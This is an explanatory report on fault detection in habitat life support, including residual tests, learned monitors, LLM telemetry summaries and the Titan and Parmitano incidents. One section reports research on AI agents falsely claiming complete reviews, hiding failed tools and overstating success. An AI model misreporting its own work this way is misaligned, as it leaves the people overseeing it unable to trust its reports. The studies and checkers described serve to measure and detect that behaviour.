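A correct reading can still fail to set off an alarm. Suppose a removal unit takes out carbon dioxide in proportion to its concentration, so that doubling the concentration doubles the amount removed. The level settles where removal equals production. With production $G$, removal capacity $k$ and carbon dioxide pressure $p$,

$$G = kp, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G}{k}$$

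If the level is normally 2 mmHg and the unit loses 20 per cent of its capacity, the level will rise to 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 mmHg. In the four-person cabin, most of that rise would take about ten hours, and the level would then stay steady. An alarm set at 4 mmHg would not sound until the unit had lost half its capacity.

Lowering the alarm to 2.4 mmHg would catch the fault, but it would also go off whenever a fifth person moved in, because 25 per cent more production also raises the level to 2.5. The loss reduces the crew's safety margin, even though it may look harmless at that level. If the unit then stopped completely, the level would reach 5 mmHg in about three and a half hours, compared with a little over four from the normal level. Whoever sets such limits must judge which faults can be missed safely, as was the case with the warning thresholds on the Titan submersible.

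Kortenkamp and colleagues note that a robust controller can compensate for small faults without a noticeable change in the system's behaviour. Such a controller can remove even the half-millimetre rise by pushing more air through the weakened unit to hold carbon dioxide at 2 mmHg. But the unit has to work 25 per cent harder to do the same job with 80 per cent of its capacity. A monitor that records only the gas concentration will miss the fault, while one that also records fan speed or power may detect it.

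### Residual tests

A model of the cabin can help, because it gives an expected value for the circumstances. If $y(t)$ is the reading at time $t$ and $\hat{y}(t)$ is the model's prediction, the residual and the alarm rule are

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t), \qquad \text{alarm if } |r(t)| > T$$

where $T$ is the threshold. With four people aboard, the model predicts 2.0 mmHg, so a reading of 2.5 leaves a residual of 0.5. With five aboard, it predicts 2.5 and the residual is zero. The test can therefore separate a visitor from a weakening unit, provided somebody has told the software about the visitor.

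Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a minute, and its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mmHg. A fault then raises the true level by 0.3 mmHg, as a loss of about 13 per cent of capacity would.

| Threshold | False alarms with no fault | Chance that one reading misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
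| 0.2 mmHg | about 66 a day | 16% |
| 0.3 mmHg | about 4 a day | 50% |
| 0.4 mmHg | about 1 every 11 days | 84% |

The system checks again at every reading, so even at the highest threshold it would probably catch a lasting fault within ten minutes. But a crew that hears 66 false alarms a day may well ignore the real one. Averaging nine readings cuts the random error to a third, so a threshold of 0.15 mmHg gives roughly one false alarm in two and a half years and almost never misses this fault. This delays the alarm by nine minutes, which is short compared with the four hours people have.

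Real systems perform worse than these figures because averaging reduces only errors that vary independently from one reading to the next. It does not remove errors from a drifting sensor or a slightly wrong model, and those errors limit accuracy once the random noise is gone. Averaging can also hide a brief fault, as the five-minute average did with short anomalies in the Columbus data.

### Two pounds of air and a fifth of a degree

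Small leaks are hard to see for a different reason. The space station's leak of June 2026 took two pounds (0.9 kg) a day from some 1,200 kg of air. Pressure is proportional to the mass of air multiplied by its absolute temperature, so at 295 kelvin the cooling that would cause the same drop in pressure is

$$\Delta T = 295 \times \frac{0.9}{1200} \approx 0.22\ \text{K}$$

A day's leak or a slightly cooler cabin would lower the pressure by about 77 pascals, and so would a fall of about 3 percentage points in relative humidity. Someone watching only the pressure gauge could not tell which had happened.

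The leak can be detected by calculating the mass of air from pressure, temperature and humidity together. This requires measuring the average temperature to better than 0.2 K across modules with warm electronics and cold walls. Detection is easier over a longer period because the lost air accumulates, while indoor temperature and humidity only fluctuate. After ten days, the loss lowers the pressure as much as cooling of more than 2 K would. If the crew has been topping up the air, however, the pressure may not have fallen at all, and the leak shows up instead as gas missing from the supply tanks.

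Now suppose that on the day of the leak the thermometer reading drifts down by 0.22 K while the real temperature stays the same. The model uses this false reading to predict a pressure drop of 77 pascals, which is the same drop that the working pressure gauge measures. The residual is therefore zero, even though 0.9 kg of air has leaked out.

A residual test can detect only disagreement between the readings and the model. If an error changes the readings to another set that fits the model, no threshold will catch it. Comparing two carbon dioxide sensors fails in the same way if a technician calibrated both from the same mislabelled bottle, which is a common-cause failure. Both read 0.5 mmHg low, so the difference between them is zero. Detecting such an error requires another measurement that the error does not affect.

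### Models that learn the fault

Engineers can write the cabin model from physics or let software learn it from data. A learned model can pick up relations that nobody wrote down, but it also depends on a person or program deciding which data count as normal.

That decision becomes risky when the model keeps updating itself. Updating is useful because crews change and equipment ages, so a model frozen at launch may produce more false alarms every month. *Enhanced adaptive autoencoder framework for continuous monitoring* (2025), for example, tested an adaptive detector on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant.

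A simple example shows the danger. Suppose the software compares each day's carbon dioxide with a running average that adapts over about a week, and a failing unit lets the level creep up by 0.02 mmHg a day. The average creeps up too, lagging behind by the daily rise multiplied by the adaptation time:

$$0.02 \times 7 = 0.14\ \text{mmHg}$$

An alarm threshold of 0.3 mmHg on the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, would never trip, because after 100 days the cabin level would have risen from 2 to 4 mmHg while the residual was still 0.14 mmHg. A fixed limit on the cabin level, or a second comparison with the habitat's readings from its first month, would reveal the change. Freezing the model does not help if the decline had already begun in the training data, because the model will have learned the decline as normal behavior.

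An autoencoder, like the one a team tried on Columbus, is a residual test with a learned model. The network reproduces its input, and the residual is the error in that copy. In a sealed module of fixed volume, for instance, temperature and pressure rise and fall together, so a network trained on healthy data can reproduce pairs of readings that follow this pattern. If the thermometer sticks while the pressure changes, the readings no longer fit the pattern and the copy does not match them.

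*Sensor Fault Detection in Smart Extraterrestrial Habitats Using Unsupervised Learning* (Wang, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2024) uses convolutional autoencoders, which look for short patterns in the data, to detect anomalies in a habitat's temperature and pressure sensors without labelled examples of faults. The team tested them in HabSim, a simulated habitat. A later paper, *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Sensor Networks for Extraterrestrial Habitats* (Wang, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025), explains that meteorite impacts, fire, radiation and dust can all damage sensors, and that the habitat's management software needs to exclude bad data before it makes decisions.

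In a simulator, researchers can break a sensor at a known moment, which nobody would do on an inhabited station. But the network then learns the simulator's physics and noise, so its success there does not give a detection rate for a real habitat. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes an autoencoder for a space launcher and reports promising tests on simulated data, but concludes that operational use will require tests with real data. Combinations of faults are another difficulty. Moreno Haro, Oliveira-Filho and colleagues (2025), who work on a related type of network, say that existing methods are limited when several types of sensor failure need analysis at once.

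Excluding data that seems faulty can hide a real emergency. A meteorite can damage a pressure sensor or puncture the hull, and in either case the pressure reading suddenly stops matching the other sensors. If software misclassifies a puncture as a sensor fault and discards the reading, it loses the evidence of the leak. The next step in this research, which Wang covers in a thesis on habitat monitoring, is "accommodation", or keeping the system working despite a faulty sensor. Accommodation often substitutes an estimate for the missing reading. An estimate learned from normal operation would tend to look normal, so a misdiagnosis could make the display show normal pressure in a leaking module.

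### Inputs unlike the training data

An autoencoder flags readings that it reconstructs badly, but a flexible network may reconstruct an abnormal pattern well enough that the error stays small and the system reports no fault. A classifier has a worse problem because it must assign every reading to one of its existing categories. If those are only "normal", "fan fault" and "valve fault", it may label readings from a blocked filter "normal" because that is the closest match.

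General-purpose language models were trained on far more varied text, but little of it was spacecraft telemetry, the stream of measurements that a spacecraft sends home. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* gave a model called Qwen3 a 2,000-second record of 45 signals from the satellite with the faulty gyroscope, with the fault starting halfway through. The model raised timely and continuous alarms once the fault began, but when it was given no worked examples, it also raised false alarms beforehand. One past event is weak evidence either way. *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for self-repairing satellites, reports less encouraging results across nine tasks. Off-the-shelf language models handled single signals reasonably well but broke down when they had to consider many together. Detecting a leak in a module requires reading the pressure alongside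 temperature and humidity.

Models also make errors when the meaning of a reading depends on context. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) found that a model might flag a spike in airflow because it was statistically extreme, where an expert would recognise it as normal for peak cooling hours in summer. *SmartBench* (2026) asked models to explain anomalies in smart homes. Most gave valid explanations for fewer than 70 per cent, and the best reached 74 per cent on anomalies that made sense without context. When the explanation depended on what people in the home were doing, even the best model's average score was below the benchmark's threshold for a valid answer. Such cases are common in life support, where the same carbon dioxide reading can mean a failing unit or an exercise session.

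### Summaries that omit or invent readings

The last step is turning data into words. The evidence on this step comes from medicine, industry and general benchmarks, so applying it to life support takes some care.

In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write daily summaries of data from people living with dementia at home. The researchers used fixed rules to identify abnormal events, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90, and counted how many the summaries mentioned. They used 100 days of patient data set aside for the test.

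| What the model received | Share of abnormal readings mentioned |
|---|---|
| Raw numbers as text | 0 to 2.1% |
| Averages, extremes and abnormality flags | 18.8 to 36.7% |
| Annotated graphs | 45.7% |

The middle row is the most troubling because the models left out most of the abnormal readings even though the input had already marked them. Clear summaries were not necessarily complete. One model that worked from raw numbers scored 4 out of 5 for clarity, yet its summaries mentioned no abnormal events.

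The percentages need some caution. The scoring was strict, because a summary had to name the measurement and call it abnormal, not just state a high figure. The text tests used fairly small models, while the graphs went to a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gain from graphs may partly reflect a better model. Newer models may do better on all three. Even so, the test measures the right thing for a habitat, where a summary that omits the one bad reading would falsely indicate that all is well.

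Models also make up readings. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a model described an index as having "increased steadily" when the index had dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. The model also put the peak in the wrong year. When the researchers gave it the graph without the numbers, it made up values, including a spike to 105 that was not in the plot.

A test on nuclear equipment went better. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to live sensor data and a simulation's predictions. The model quoted readings correctly to two decimal places, asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous, and flagged inconsistent data such as negative flow rates. Ordinary software had already put the readings into clear sentences, which probably helped. Negative flow rates are also easy to catch with a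 simple rule. A plausible reading of 2.0 mmHg from a stuck sensor would be a harder test.

The amount of work given to the language model therefore matters. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant at two gas-fired power plants. In an early version, an AI model read the plant's control diagrams from a 6,979-page document, and only about half the connections it extracted were right. The team then learned that the original design software could export the same information directly. They now recommend using conventional software to retrieve the evidence and the language model to interpret questions and explain the answers.

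Conventional software can also check the wording afterwards. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) required models to quote their source word for word, which exposed invented content, and compared the output of independent models, which exposed omissions. With six kinds of check, the system stopped every error in the values it went on to use, including errors the researchers planted. This result comes from one test campaign with well-defined documents. Comparing models also fails if they all leave out the same reading.

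### Reports on the software's own work

An assistant may also have to report what it has done. Suppose a crew asks it to check 40 equipment logs overnight, and in the morning it reports that all 40 are normal. The crew needs to know whether the assistant opened every log.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, with a few planted defects. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. They then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened, counting a whole file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

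In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 review runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8 per cent of those runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent, and admitted it in only about a fifth. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had at least opened every file. Requiring the agents to share the work among helper agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

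These rates don't transfer directly to habitats. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but did not test this. Still, nobody had asked the agents to conceal anything, and they could have disclosed the unread files in a sentence.

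An AI agent can hide the failure of a tool it depends on. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disabled the tools that agents needed to read a file, or gave them files that lacked the necessary information, to see whether they would admit that they could not do the job. According to a summary by Smyth and colleagues, agents sometimes concealed the problem and reported success. In a habitat, an assistant that did this might lose its connection to an air sensor and still report the air as normal.

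In everyday use the problem is less frequent but still common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, 69 per cent overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

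The team also built an automated checker that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points better than prompting the same model to look for unfaithful claims. A habitat could use such a checker to verify an assistant's claim that it opened all 40 logs. The checker would not catch errors in the logs themselves, so an assistant that accurately copies 2.0 mmHg from a frozen sensor would pass.

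## What happened when warnings that people noticed were explained away?

People sometimes have good evidence of a fault but carry on because somebody offers a harmless explanation and nobody tests it. This happened with the submersible Titan in July 2022, eleven months before its hull collapsed, and with an astronaut's helmet on the International Space Station in July 2013. Neither case involved AI. Investigators examined both in detail, so it is fairly clear what people knew at the time and which check would have shown they were wrong.

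### The Titan's hull monitor

OceanGate, an American company, built the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Up to five people sat in a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The cylinder's wall was five inches (13 cm) thick and made of five equal layers with a film of adhesive between them.

*Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how OceanGate monitored the submersible's hull. Staff told investigators they had no practical way to inspect the hull between dives. The thick wall weakened ultrasound signals, and a coating and outer fairings hid the surface. OceanGate relied instead on sensors attached to the hull. Eight acoustic sensors picked up the sound of cracking, and sixteen strain gauges, eight around the hull's circumference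 and eight along its length, measured how far it deformed under pressure.

The software counted a "hit" whenever a sound passed a set threshold. OceanGate took these hits as a sign that tiny cracks were forming. The pilot saw a yellow warning at 30 hits and a red one at 50, at which point the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive. The count reset to zero for each dive, and hits at the surface were not included.

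Because the count was reset for each dive, a hull that produced 29 hits on each of the Titan's 13 dives to the wreck would have reached 377 without triggering a yellow light. Resetting made some sense, since even healthy carbon fibre makes some noise and a running total would eventually pass any limit. But the warning lights could not compare one dive with another, so a person had to. A simple count also gives a loud crack the same weight as a faint one, as long as both pass the threshold.

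The limits of 30 and 50 had a weak basis too. OceanGate derived them from its first full-size hull, which it tested after an employee found a crack in 2019, and from scale models it built afterwards. None of these had the glued layers of the final hull. OceanGate never tested a glued-layer hull to destruction at any scale, so nobody knew what one would sound like as it failed. The company assumed that the final hull would gradually become noisier, as the earlier ones had, and that it could then retire the hull safely.

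It had some reason for confidence, because the monitoring method had worked once, on a different kind of hull. In August 2020, staff stopped a pressure test on a scale model at the equivalent of 2,500 metres because the monitoring data showed that the model was about to fail.

### The bang on dive 80

On 15 July 2022, the Titan was returning from the wreck on its 80th dive when the people inside and the crew of a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Between about 15:15 and 15:30, the sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity and some of the strain gauge readings jumped. Witnesses placed the bang during the ascent, but the NTSB concluded that the damage probably occurred after the Titan had surfaced. If so, the monitor's rules excluded the acoustic hits from its count.

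People on the expedition heard that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. OceanGate's chief executive, who was also one of its two trained pilots, looked at the strain and acoustic data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

The Titan dived three more times in the next eight days, twice to 3,840 metres and once to 2,954, and came back each time. These safe returns were a much weaker test of the hull than they may have felt. If the bang had left the hull with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing on each dive, it would still have survived all three 73 per cent of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), so three safe returns do little to distinguish a sound hull from a dangerous one. The strain data from the dives provided much better evidence.

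### Strain against depth

Strain is the change in an object's length divided by its original length. As a submersible descends, the water squeezes it harder and the hull shrinks slightly. In a healthy hull the strain $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the outside pressure $p$, and the pressure is proportional to the depth $d$:

$$\varepsilon = kp = k\rho g d$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of seawater, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $k$ depends on the shape and stiffness of the hull. The graph of strain against depth is a straight line, and every dive by an undamaged hull should follow the same line, however fast the pilot descends.

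OceanGate plotted strain against time, alongside a second curve for depth. The shape of a strain curve plotted this way depends on how the pilot dived. After ten minutes, a submersible descending at 30 metres a minute is at 300 metres. At 25 metres a minute it is at 250 metres, and its strain gauges read a sixth less even though nothing is wrong with the hull. Anyone comparing the strain and depth curves would have to correct for this by eye.

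NTSB investigators plotted the same data against depth, a standard way to study how materials behave under load. Through dive 80, the strain followed a straight line at all depths. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the line from some gauges curved at depths of less than 500 metres. The Titan descended through that zone in about 17 minutes of an eight-hour dive, so on a time graph 20 centimetres wide, that part would take up about 7 millimetres.

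The investigators attributed the curve to delamination, the separation of layers within the wall. Near the surface, the separated layers responded to pressure differently from a solid wall, but at greater depths they behaved much as the intact hull had. The gauges still gave their usual straight line at those depths, which was also evidence against a faulty gauge.

The normal readings at depth were no proof of strength. How much a wall shortens when squeezed depends mainly on its total thickness, which stays the same when it splits. Its resistance to buckling depends on its stiffness in bending, which rises with the cube of the thickness. If the innermost inch separates from the other four and the two parts can slide freely, the bending stiffness falls to

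$$\frac{1^3 + 4^3}{5^3} = \frac{65}{125} = 52\%$$

of its original value. This is an idealised calculation, but it shows how a gauge can give nearly the same reading at 3,000 metres on a hull that has become far easier to buckle. The wreckage did show a separation between the first and second layers. Rubbed adhesive and wear debris indicated that it existed before the collapse.

### Three silent channels

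Three of the eight acoustic sensors, on channels 1, 3 and 5, registered nothing in any of the 2022 dives for which investigators had data. A hit counter reads zero whether the hull is quiet or the sensor is dead. People in a separate boat heard the bang on dive 80, but these three sensors, which were on the hull, did not register it. Faulty channels seem the most likely explanation, although the NTSB did not settle the question.

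Dead channels would also have made the warning system less sensitive. If each sensor mostly picks up cracks close to it, and cracks form evenly around the hull, five working sensors would record about 31 hits when all eight would have recorded 50, and the pilot would see a yellow light instead of a red one. Engineers commonly test acoustic sensors by snapping a pencil lead against the structure, which takes a few seconds per sensor.

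### What the investigators concluded

The instruments had recorded the damage, but the NTSB concluded that OceanGate's analysis of the data was flawed, so the company did not realise that the hull was damaged after dive 80 and needed to come out of service immediately. The acoustic sensors registered activity on the later dives, but never enough to trigger a warning.

The NTSB had some benefit of hindsight, because it knew the hull had failed and could look for the dive on which the data changed. Somebody at OceanGate in July 2022 would have had fewer dives to compare, because the surviving data from 2021 did not include depth. Still, the comparison needed only a few dives with good data from before the bang, and OceanGate had complete records of dives 75, 76 and 79.

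The damage from dive 80 only partly explains the Titan's collapse. The hull survived two more dives to the wreck, so the NTSB concluded that something weakened it further after dive 82. OceanGate had left the Titan outdoors through part of a Canadian winter, when any water inside the wall could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 it also towed the Titan about 2,900 nautical miles across open ocean, instead of carrying it on a ship's deck as on earlier expeditions. The monitor ran only during dives, so it could not record any damage from the storage or the tow.

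On 18 June 2023 the Titan went below 10 metres for the first time that year. Its hull collapsed at 3,363 metres, killing all five people aboard. The collapse destroyed the data from that dive, so nobody can say whether the pilot saw a warning.

The NTSB named OceanGate's inadequate engineering process as the probable cause, and listed the flawed analysis of the monitoring data and weak regulation as contributing factors. The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) investigated separately, and its report has one chapter on the misuse of the monitor and another on the shift in strain after dive 80. Jason Neubauer, who chaired that investigation, called the deaths preventable, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*.

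The NTSB made four recommendations, all to the Coast Guard. It asked for an expert panel on how people now use submersibles, new American rules based on the panel's findings, and an update to guidance from 1993. It also asked the Coast Guard to propose that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, make its voluntary guidelines for passenger submersibles compulsory. The recommendations deal mainly with outside oversight, and none sets a technical standard for hull monitors.

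That emphasis fits what had happened inside the company. In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations reported visible delamination in the first hull, and the company dismissed him within days. In 2019, its first director of engineering told the chief executive that the cracked hull was "done" and refused to approve an expedition in it. He lost his job soon afterwards, though OceanGate later scrapped the hull. The Titan had no certificate from a classification society, an independent body that checks ships against technical standards. The nine other submersibles known to be capable of reaching 4,000 metres all met such a society's rules or a military standard. American law also required the Coast Guard to inspect the Titan because it carried paying passengers, but OceanGate never arranged an inspection. As a result, no outside inspector was there to ask for a better graph before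 dive 81.

### Half a litre in a helmet

A spacesuit is a very small closed habitat, with its own oxygen supply, carbon dioxide removal and cooling. On 9 July 2013 the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano made his first spacewalk from the International Space Station, with the American Chris Cassidy. As the airlock filled with air again, Parmitano noticed water in his helmet. The crew found almost half a litre of water when they took the helmet off.

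Spacesuits carry a bag of drinking water. Harwood (2014), in *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak*, reports that the two astronauts first suggested that the bag had leaked, and that engineers on the ground agreed. (An EVA, or extravehicular activity, is a spacewalk.) The crew replaced the bag, nobody investigated other causes, and the next spacewalk went ahead a week later as planned.

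The crew and the ground agreed on the diagnosis, but their agreement added little evidence that it was correct. The engineers had heard the crew's explanation, and both groups already believed that drink bags leak. Agreement also added little evidence in NASA's mock habitat when crew and flight controllers both followed one diagnosis tool.

### Twenty-three minutes

Chris Hansen chaired the NASA board that investigated the second spacewalk, on 16 July. Hansen (2019), in *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned*, gives a timeline of it:

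| Minutes into the spacewalk | Event |
|---|---|
| 38 | The carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit fails |
| 44 | Parmitano reports water at the back of his head |
| 67 | Mission control ends the spacewalk |
| 73 | Parmitano is back at the airlock |
| 101 | The crew take off his helmet |

Flight controllers did not consider the failed sensor a major problem. They said they would monitor the suit's other data and how Parmitano felt, and they saw no sign that carbon dioxide was building up. That was a sensible response to a single broken sensor, but this one sampled gas from the suit's ventilation loop, and moisture can stop such a sensor working. When Parmitano reported water six minutes later, the two events together suggested water in the ventilation loop, which a drink bag could not easily explain.

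Cassidy again suggested that the drink bag was the source of the water and asked whether Parmitano could suck it dry. By then there was good evidence against that idea. The crew had replaced the bag since the first leak, which should have fixed the problem if the old bag had caused it. Two faulty bags in a week were possible but much less likely than one fault elsewhere in the suit. Parmitano doubted that the bag could account for so much water, and reported that the amount was increasing.

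By Hansen's timeline, mission control ordered the return 23 minutes after his first report, and the helmet came off 34 minutes later. Roughly 1.4 litres of water entered the helmet in all. If it came in at a steady rate over those 57 minutes, nearly 0.6 litres, or 40 per cent, entered while people were still discussing the source.

On the way back, the water moved from the back of Parmitano's head to his face and covered his eyes, ears and nose. He could see so little that he followed his safety tether to the airlock. Water also got into his communications equipment, which began to fail intermittently. While the airlock refilled with air, he and Cassidy communicated by squeezing hands.

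The ground team did not understand how serious this had been until the crew described it several hours later. The team had heard Parmitano speak calmly and then heard very little, because the fault that endangered him was also cutting off his reports when he most needed to make them.

### How the water got in

Steele, Metselaar and colleagues trace the leak to the suit's water separator in *Failure Analysis Results and Corrective Actions Implemented for the Extravehicular Mobility Unit*. A fan in the suit blows oxygen over the wearer's head, and a pump sends cooling water through tubes in the undergarment. Moisture from breath and sweat condenses in a heat exchanger. The separator, a drum spinning at 19,300 revolutions a minute on the same shaft as the fan and pump, removes this water from the gas and returns it to the water circuit. Some of the cooling water also runs through the separator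 continuously to remove gas bubbles.

Inside the drum, water passes through eight small holes into a collecting trough. In Parmitano's suit, silica and related minerals had blocked all eight. The water spilled into the ventilation loop, flowed around the fan and came out of the air inlet behind his head.

The silica came from equipment meant to keep the suit's water clean. In 2004, contamination had begun to jam the suits' cooling pumps, so NASA started running the water through filter beds of resin that captures dissolved impurities. Workers on the ground had prepared some beds with poor-quality water, which used up the resin early. Once a bed was full, impurities that bound more strongly to the resin displaced the silica back into the water. By 14 August 2012, one exhausted bed was releasing silica into Parmitano's suit. With nothing to show them that the resin had run out, the crew connected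 that bed to the suit twice more before the accident.

Engineers also had reason to think that such a leak could not reach the helmet, because in ground tests, water that built up in this part of the suit stalled the fan and shut the system down first. In weightlessness, the water did not pool in the same way and could get past the fan. Hansen told Scientific American that the combination of a complex system and water in zero gravity was impossible to test on the ground.

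It was quite easy to test in orbit whether the suit itself leaked. The day after the accident, the station's crew began running the suit with nobody in it. They pressurised it and started the cooling water, and within about three minutes water came into the helmet, which showed that the suit was leaking. It took until late October, with further tests and the replacement of several parts, to trace the fault to the assembly containing the fan, pump and separator.

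### Why nobody ran the test a week earlier

Hansen lists five root causes for the second spacewalk:

- The station programme put great emphasis on using the crew's time for research.
- People in the station community believed that drink bags leak.
- Flight controllers saw the formal process for reporting anomalies as a lot of work, and were reluctant to start it.
- Nobody applied what was known about water in weightlessness to water coming from the ventilation loop.
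- People had come to regard small amounts of water in the helmet as normal.

Several of these made asking a question burdensome, or made it seem so. According to Harwood, team members expected managers to refuse requests for non-science crew time, so they planned without it. Some worried that investigating the drink bag would start a long process, interfere with preparations for the next spacewalk and find nothing important. The board observed that junior staff were in effect making risk decisions for the whole programme without a full view of the risks.

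The last cause on Hansen's list is an example of normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in her study of the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster. When equipment repeatedly behaves in a way its designers did not intend and nothing terrible follows, people gradually come to accept that behaviour, because each uneventful occasion seems to confirm that it is harmless. NASA's board discussed the idea with a former astronaut, Mike Mullane, according to its full report, *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013).

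Even careful people can explain away a warning. Small amounts of water in a helmet usually were harmless, and a team that stopped work for each one would nearly always have done so unnecessarily. But "water in the helmet" described both a few drops and half a litre, so people applied the familiar explanation to both, even though past experience with drops was little guide to half a litre.

Something similar seems to have happened with noises on the Titan. People aboard reported cracking sounds from the first hull on several dives in 2019. In July 2021 the chief executive heard a noise from the second hull that he compared to a ruler slapping a table, and the dives continued. On the day of the collapse, the support ship lost contact with the Titan at about 10:48. The ship's captain recalled that OceanGate did not treat this as an emergency, and an engineer explained that the Titan had lost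 contact on earlier missions too. The ship called for help about eight hours later. The delay could not have caused any deaths in this case, but it could have if the submersible had been stuck on the seabed with limited air.

Normalisation of deviance differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's report, which psychologists have studied in experiments. In Parmitano's case, the reassurance came from people, not from a display showing that the suit was dry.

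### A film of water in 2022

On 23 March 2022, the crew found water in another helmet after the German astronaut Matthias Maurer returned to the airlock from a spacewalk. The thin film was 8 to 10 inches (20 to 25 cm) across, according to *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response*, and covered up to half of his visor, according to Digital Trends' *NASA to restart spacewalks at ISS following safety scare*. Even if the film were one millimetre thick, it would have held only about 40 millilitres, less than a tenth of what Parmitano's first leak had produced.

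By then, spacewalkers had more protection against water in their helmets. *Excess Water in Astronaut Helmet During EVA on ISS* (Weislogel, Krishcko and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes after 2013, which included limits on water quality, more monitoring and new instructions for dealing with water in a helmet. NASA had also added an absorbent pad at the back of the helmet and a snorkel that lets the wearer breathe from a drier part of the suit. The pad and snorkel help wherever the water comes from, even if the first diagnosis is wrong. NASA already had reason to value this in December 2013, when its astronauts made two spacewalks to replace the station's failed ammonia pump before anyone had traced the source of the contamination, though neither suit leaked.

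NASA responded much more strongly to the smaller leak, stopping all planned spacewalks in these suits in May 2022. SpaceNews reported at the time that tests had found no sign of contamination in the suit's water, and that NASA would bring the suit back to Earth for a detailed inspection. In 2013, NASA had allowed a second spacewalk a week after half a litre of water appeared, because it accepted an untested explanation for the water.

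The explanation was again fairly harmless. Investigators took the hardware apart and found no failure. They concluded that the heat exchanger had most likely let some condensed water through because it had so much moisture to handle, as it would when an astronaut works hard and sweats. NASA now accepts that small amounts of water can reach the helmet this way. Its attitude in 2013 was superficially similar, but this time engineers had tested the water, examined the parts and analysed how much moisture the suit could handle. The cause is still not certain, so the pads remain useful.

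Weislogel and colleagues also tested two more absorbers aboard the station. These and the existing pad can hold about a litre, and the cloth cap that carries the headset can soak up another 250 millilitres. The total is still a little less than the amount of water in Parmitano's helmet. The researchers also confirmed that people struggle to judge by eye how much water is in a helmet, which suggests that an instruction to return should not depend on the wearer's estimate. An astronaut can follow "come in if you see water that moves" more easily than "come in at 200 millilitres".

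They also designed a small trap to catch water before it reached the helmet. In ground tests it caught all the water at a flow of 2 millilitres a minute. Parmitano's helmet had filled at an average of about 25 millilitres a minute, so the trap suits the milder problem of 2022. NASA stopped work on the trap in January 2023 but left open the possibility of testing it in orbit.

### Which check would have settled it?

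| | Titan, July 2022 | Parmitano's suit, July 2013 | Maurer's suit, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | People in the Titan and in a nearby boat | Parmitano | The crew, in the airlock |
| Who decided | OceanGate's chief executive | Engineers and flight controllers, with the crew agreeing | NASA station managers |
| Harmless explanation | The hull moved in its cradle | The drink bag leaked | Heavy sweating overloaded the heat exchanger |
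| Evidence available | Acoustic burst, jump in strain, records of earlier dives | Half a litre of water, then a second leak with a new bag and a failed sensor | Film on the visor, damp pad, water samples |
| Check that separates the explanations | Compare strain at each depth before and after the bang | Run the suit with nobody in it | Take the suit apart and test the water |

A check is useful when the competing explanations predict different results. If the Titan's hull had only shifted in its cradle, the strain gauges might have jumped once, but on the next dive strain should have varied with depth as it had before. If layers of the hull had separated, that relationship should have changed. Listening for another bang could not show which had happened, because a damaged hull can be quiet for several dives.

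OceanGate could probably have made this comparison without risking anyone. The change appeared at depths shallower than 500 metres, so a shallow dive with nobody aboard might have been enough to reveal it. Another option was a pressure chamber, which OceanGate had used for both of its full-size hulls. The chief executive did suggest diving again, which was an experiment of a kind, but he put people aboard, and OceanGate then plotted the results in a way that hid the change.

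The drink-bag explanation implied that an empty spacesuit without a bag would stay dry. Another check may have been possible with almost no crew time. The crew refill the suit's water tank after a spacewalk, and Steele and colleagues report that the refill on 16 July confirmed how much water had escaped. Water from the drink bag would not have come out of that tank, so an unexpectedly large refill after the first leak would have pointed to the suit's cooling water. The suit also uses up water to keep its wearer cool, so engineers would have needed to know the normal consumption to well within half a litre. Tracking how much air is added to maintain a station's pressure can reveal a slow leak in the same way.

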